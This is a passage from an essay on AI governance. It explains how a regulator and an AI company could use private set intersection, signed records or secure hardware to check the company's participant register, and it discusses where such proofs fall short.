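The rule could also stay secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park earlier proposed cryptographic proofs for secret surveillance law, where the public can't read the court's rulings. The White House could commit to its unpublished AI framework in the same way and later prove that it had not changed the rules for a favored company, though people would still not know whether the rules were good.

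### Measuring coverage with two secret lists

Suppose a regulator has a confidential list of 1,000 critical operators, and the company has its register of 200 participants. They can use a technique called private set intersection to count the organizations on both lists without showing each other their lists.

In one common version, each side chooses a secret number and uses it to scramble names:

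1. Both sides turn each name into a number by the same public method.
2. The company raises each of its numbers to the power of its secret number, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, and sends the results to the regulator. The regulator does the same with its own list and secret number.
3. Each side scrambles the other's results again with its own secret number. The regulator shuffles the company's entries before returning them, so that the company can't tell which is which.
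4. The company counts how many values appear in both double-scrambled lists.

This works because scrambling in either order gives the same result. In a small example, Alder Valley Water becomes the number 7, the company's secret is 3, the regulator's is 5, and the prime is 23. Each side raises the number it has to the power of its secret, divides by 23, and keeps the remainder. If the company goes first, it calculates 7<sup>3</sup> = 343, which leaves a remainder of 21, and the regulator turns 21 into 14. If the regulator goes first, it turns 7 into 17, and the company turns 17 into 14. Because both results are 14, the company can count a match without knowing that it is Alder Valley. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can work backward to the secrets.

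If 150 names match, coverage is 15 percent. The two sides could publish that figure without showing the public either list. The US government could use the same method with its confidential list of systemically important entities.

Either side could abuse this method. A regulator could submit a list of one real name and 999 invented ones, and learn from the answer whether that organization was a participant. A company could inflate its reported coverage by listing operators it had never admitted. Both sides should therefore commit to their lists beforehand and let an examiner check them. They also need shared identification numbers, because "Alder Valley Water" and "Alder Valley Water District" would not match.

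A cleared reviewer could compare the lists in an afternoon, so the cryptography is worth using mainly when the two sides can't agree on a reviewer, as might happen with a South Korean regulator and an American AI company.

Secure hardware is another option. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran AI safety tests in a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents secret and lets others check which program it is running. An AI developer and an auditor who don't trust each other can use it without revealing the model or the test questions. A company and a regulator could compare their lists in the same way, though they would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

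### False entries and missing participants

A proof cannot show that the records behind it are true. If the company writes that a utility serves 400,000 people when it serves 40,000, the application will pass the rule and the proof will still be valid. Digital signatures from outside bodies would help. For example, if a water regulator signed a statement of how many people each utility serves, the company could prove that the figure in its register has the regulator's valid signature. The public would then rely on the regulator rather than the company for that figure.

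Missing records are harder to deal with. Refused applicants can check that their applications are on the published list and complain if they are not, but a favored customer who was left off has reason to keep quiet. The company could therefore publish 900 valid proofs and still have a 201st participant who is not on the list.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their system for courts, where the match between logged and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". They rely partly on the participants to watch one another. A technology company that receives a forged order can report the agency, and an agency can report a company that fails to log its response. If the two collude and post nothing, the last safeguard is a judge who asks for the paperwork when the data is used as evidence at trial.

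An AI company and a favored customer would face no such trial. Someone would still have to check the register against billing records and access keys, and would need to see the names to do it.
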